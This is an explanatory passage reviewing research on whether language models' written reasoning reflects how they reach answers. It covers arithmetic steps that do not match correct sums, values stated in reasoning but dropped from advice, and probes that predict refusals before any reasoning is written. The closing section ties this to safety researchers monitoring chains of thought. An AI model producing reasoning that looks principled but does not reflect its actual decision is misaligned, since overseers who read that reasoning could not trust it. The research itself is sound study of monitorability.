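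In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt also gave it a procedure: assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first number that isn't positive. The procedure improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew. The model had the right rule in its context and could follow it on shorter sequences, so its errors on long ones came from misapplying the rule.

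Barman and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers. Some learned to write the verdict so far, the next number and the new verdict at each step, while others learned to write only the verdicts. The models that wrote out every step stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others, but their accuracy also collapsed when the sequences got long enough.

Barman and colleagues put a procedure for adding two whole numbers in the prompt. Each step is to add the last digits of both numbers and the carry, write one digit of the result, and move on to the remaining digits. The models had to write out the state after every step and then give the sum. On 100 problems of each length, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% on five-digit numbers to 0% on 35-digit numbers, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 90% to 39%.

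The procedure still helped Qwen3-32B. At 35 digits, the model scored 26% when it had to answer at once and 14% when it reasoned in its own way. But the steps it wrote were mostly wrong. It removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but it got the carry right in only 49.4% of steps, about chance, and the new digit of the result in 14.2%. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own final step. When adding 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero into the result at every step, which would have produced 100,000, and then correctly answered 96,460.

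The model had ignored the rule, even though it had written out a long imitation of following it. The right answer must have come from the way it already adds. It is less clear why the procedure helped with longer numbers. At every step the model copied out what remained of both numbers, and those extra copies may have let the network do more computation, as filler tokens and repeated questions did in Greenblatt's tests. Barman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

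A model can state a rule correctly and still make mistakes when applying it. In tests with school word problems, Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. In a separate step, it was given each of these formulas with new numbers to put in, and got 181 right. When the new numbers were up to 13 digits long, it got 90 right, although only the arithmetic had changed.

The models had no calculator, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3's longer reasoning mode. A current model that can run code would do these sums easily. The results matter because they show that a model could write wrong steps and still reach the right answer, or write correct steps and get the answer wrong.

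### Values in the reasoning and in the reply

A model's opinion about what matters in a situation is less exact than a procedure, and so is the test of whether the model acts on that opinion. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 dilemmas in which someone asks for advice. For each one, the model first rated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic human values, such as security, achievement and tradition. Separately, it gave the advice, either at once or after four steps of written reasoning. Another model then judged which values the advice promoted.

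The alignment rate measures how well the advice matches the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random labels would score about 0.30. These are the results for four models on the same 500 dilemmas.

| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

In three of the four models, written reasoning took the advice slightly further from the stated values. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that appears principled but doesn't bring the action into line. On the full set, GPT-4o's alignment rate fell from 0.451 to 0.422. They also measured the distance between the two sets of values, coding each value as −1, 0 or 1 and computing

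D = (sum of the ten differences) / 20,

where 20 is the largest possible total. GPT-4o's distance rose from 0.1685 to 0.1785, which is a change from about 3.4 points out of 20 to about 3.6. The effect is statistically clear but small.

GPT-4o often mentioned the values of stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while security and universalism more often carried over. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training models to give socially acceptable answers removes the self-interested values from the final advice. When they tried correcting the models, rewriting the finished advice brought it closer to the stated values than correcting the reasoning did.

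If a value appears in the reasoning but not in the advice, the model has stated it and ignored it. But the comparison between stated values and advice is a weaker test than the headline suggests. The model rated the ten values in a separate task, and the reasoning prompt gave only their definitions, so the model couldn't see its own ratings when it gave advice. The scoring also counts any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral, which penalizes short, focused advice from a model that rated many values as worth encouraging. And a person can weigh ambition carefully and then recommend something else without being inconsistent.

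### Was the answer already settled?

Qwen3-32B got its sums right although its written steps were wrong, so the steps had not produced the answers. Usually the steps and the answer agree, and the text alone doesn't show whether the model had the answer before it wrote the steps. Researchers have tried to find out by reading the answer from inside the network before the model writes, and by changing what it writes.

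Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models of about 7 to 20 billion weights. They collected the models' answers to 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones, and recorded whether the model finally refused or complied. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict that decision from the model's internal activations at the first token of its reasoning, before it had written anything informative.

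The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliance, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A similar classifier that saw only the first word the model wrote did little better than chance, so the information was in the model's internal numbers. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, once the model had read the whole request.

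When the researchers pooled harmful and harmless prompts, the scores were mostly higher, between 0.90 and 0.97, but a probe can score well on that mix merely by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. More generally, a probe's success at predicting a decision doesn't show that the model has already made it. The probe may be detecting how dangerous the request sounds, which influences the decision but isn't the decision itself. A probe's failure would also prove little, because the answer could be present in a form the probe can't detect.

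Changing the written reasoning tests the cause more directly. Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought for each prompt, cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. With q as the share of those answers that refuse, they calculated

4 × q × (1 − q),

which is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. If seven of the eight agree, it is 0.44. The average was already below 0.2 when only the first fifth of the reasoning remained, and it fell further with longer pieces. Most of the writing after that point made little difference to the decision.

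The first fifth of the reasoning might still have mattered a lot. In OpenAI's ROT13 example, a model that decoded the message early and then spent a page discussing the policy would show the same pattern, even though the decoding determined the answer. To test whether reasoning affected the decision, Ri and colleagues compared answers with reasoning switched on and off, using 32 answers each way. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, so written reasoning changed it for up to 30%. With reasoning on, three of the four models became more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both, so reasoning did not make the models better at telling the two apart.

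The clearest sign of reasoning written after the fact comes from places where the text appears to reverse its position. Ri and colleagues had three other language models mark each sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. At each reversal, they generated 100 answers from the text just before it and 100 from the text just after. In about 74% of cases, at least 95 of the 100 answers generated before the reversal already agreed, so the text appeared to weigh both sides after the decision was settled.

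Other experiments add text instead of cutting it. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) tests whether long reasoning makes a model lose track of what the user asked. Between the reasoning and the answer, the researchers inserted the original request again, a brief summary of the request with an instruction to check whether it was safe, or a fixed reminder to refuse anything harmful. The fixed reminder gave the best average score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. So a rule can still change the answer after a long chain of thought if it appears close to the start of the answer. But a reminder to refuse will raise scores on harmful requests even if the model is no better at judging which requests are harmful. Ri and colleagues found this weakness in most existing safety methods, which also made models refuse more harmless requests.

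The most informative test is to replace a written step with a false one and keep the question the same. The model was using the step on that question if its answer changes to match the false one, and wasn't if its answer stays the same. Qwen3-32B's wrong carries are close to an accidental version of this experiment. Gekhman and colleagues' finding that invented facts are associated with wrong answers is evidence in the opposite direction, though they didn't insert the false facts themselves. Removing a step can also be decisive when the model does badly without it, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's hint experiment.

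### The reply from hard tasks

Researchers who think that writing is necessary on hard tasks can accept nearly all of this. Korbak and colleagues' argument is about tasks that take more steps than one forward pass allows. Deciding whether to refuse an ordinary request doesn't take that many, so it's not surprising that the decision is readable before the reasoning starts. Ri and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way, accepting that written reasoning has brought large gains in mathematics and coding and often changes the answer there.

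On this view, the effect of writing should be tested on tasks the model fails without it. Qwen3-32B can add five-digit numbers without written steps, so mistakes in those steps do little harm. With larger numbers, a model that could carry out the written procedure correctly would get every sum right, while one that answered immediately would not. The ROT13 request is a similar case in safety, because a model can't recall the right policy until it knows what the user is asking, and decoding a long message letter by letter takes many steps. Training a probe on coded requests would show whether the decision still appears before the reasoning.

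The reply has two limits. First, how hard a task is depends on the model. Without writing, GPT-6 Astra can do some tasks that GPT-4o could not, so a claim that writing is necessary has to specify the model and the task. Second, even where writing is necessary, it may not be sufficient, as GPT-4.1-mini's well-described strategies show.

Safety researchers who read chains of thought also face the problem that the hard part of a task may not be the part that matters for safety. A model may have to write out the steps of a long calculation, where a mistake would be easy to see. Deciding whether to go along with a harmful request is a much shorter step, and Ri and colleagues could usually predict the outcome before the model wrote anything.
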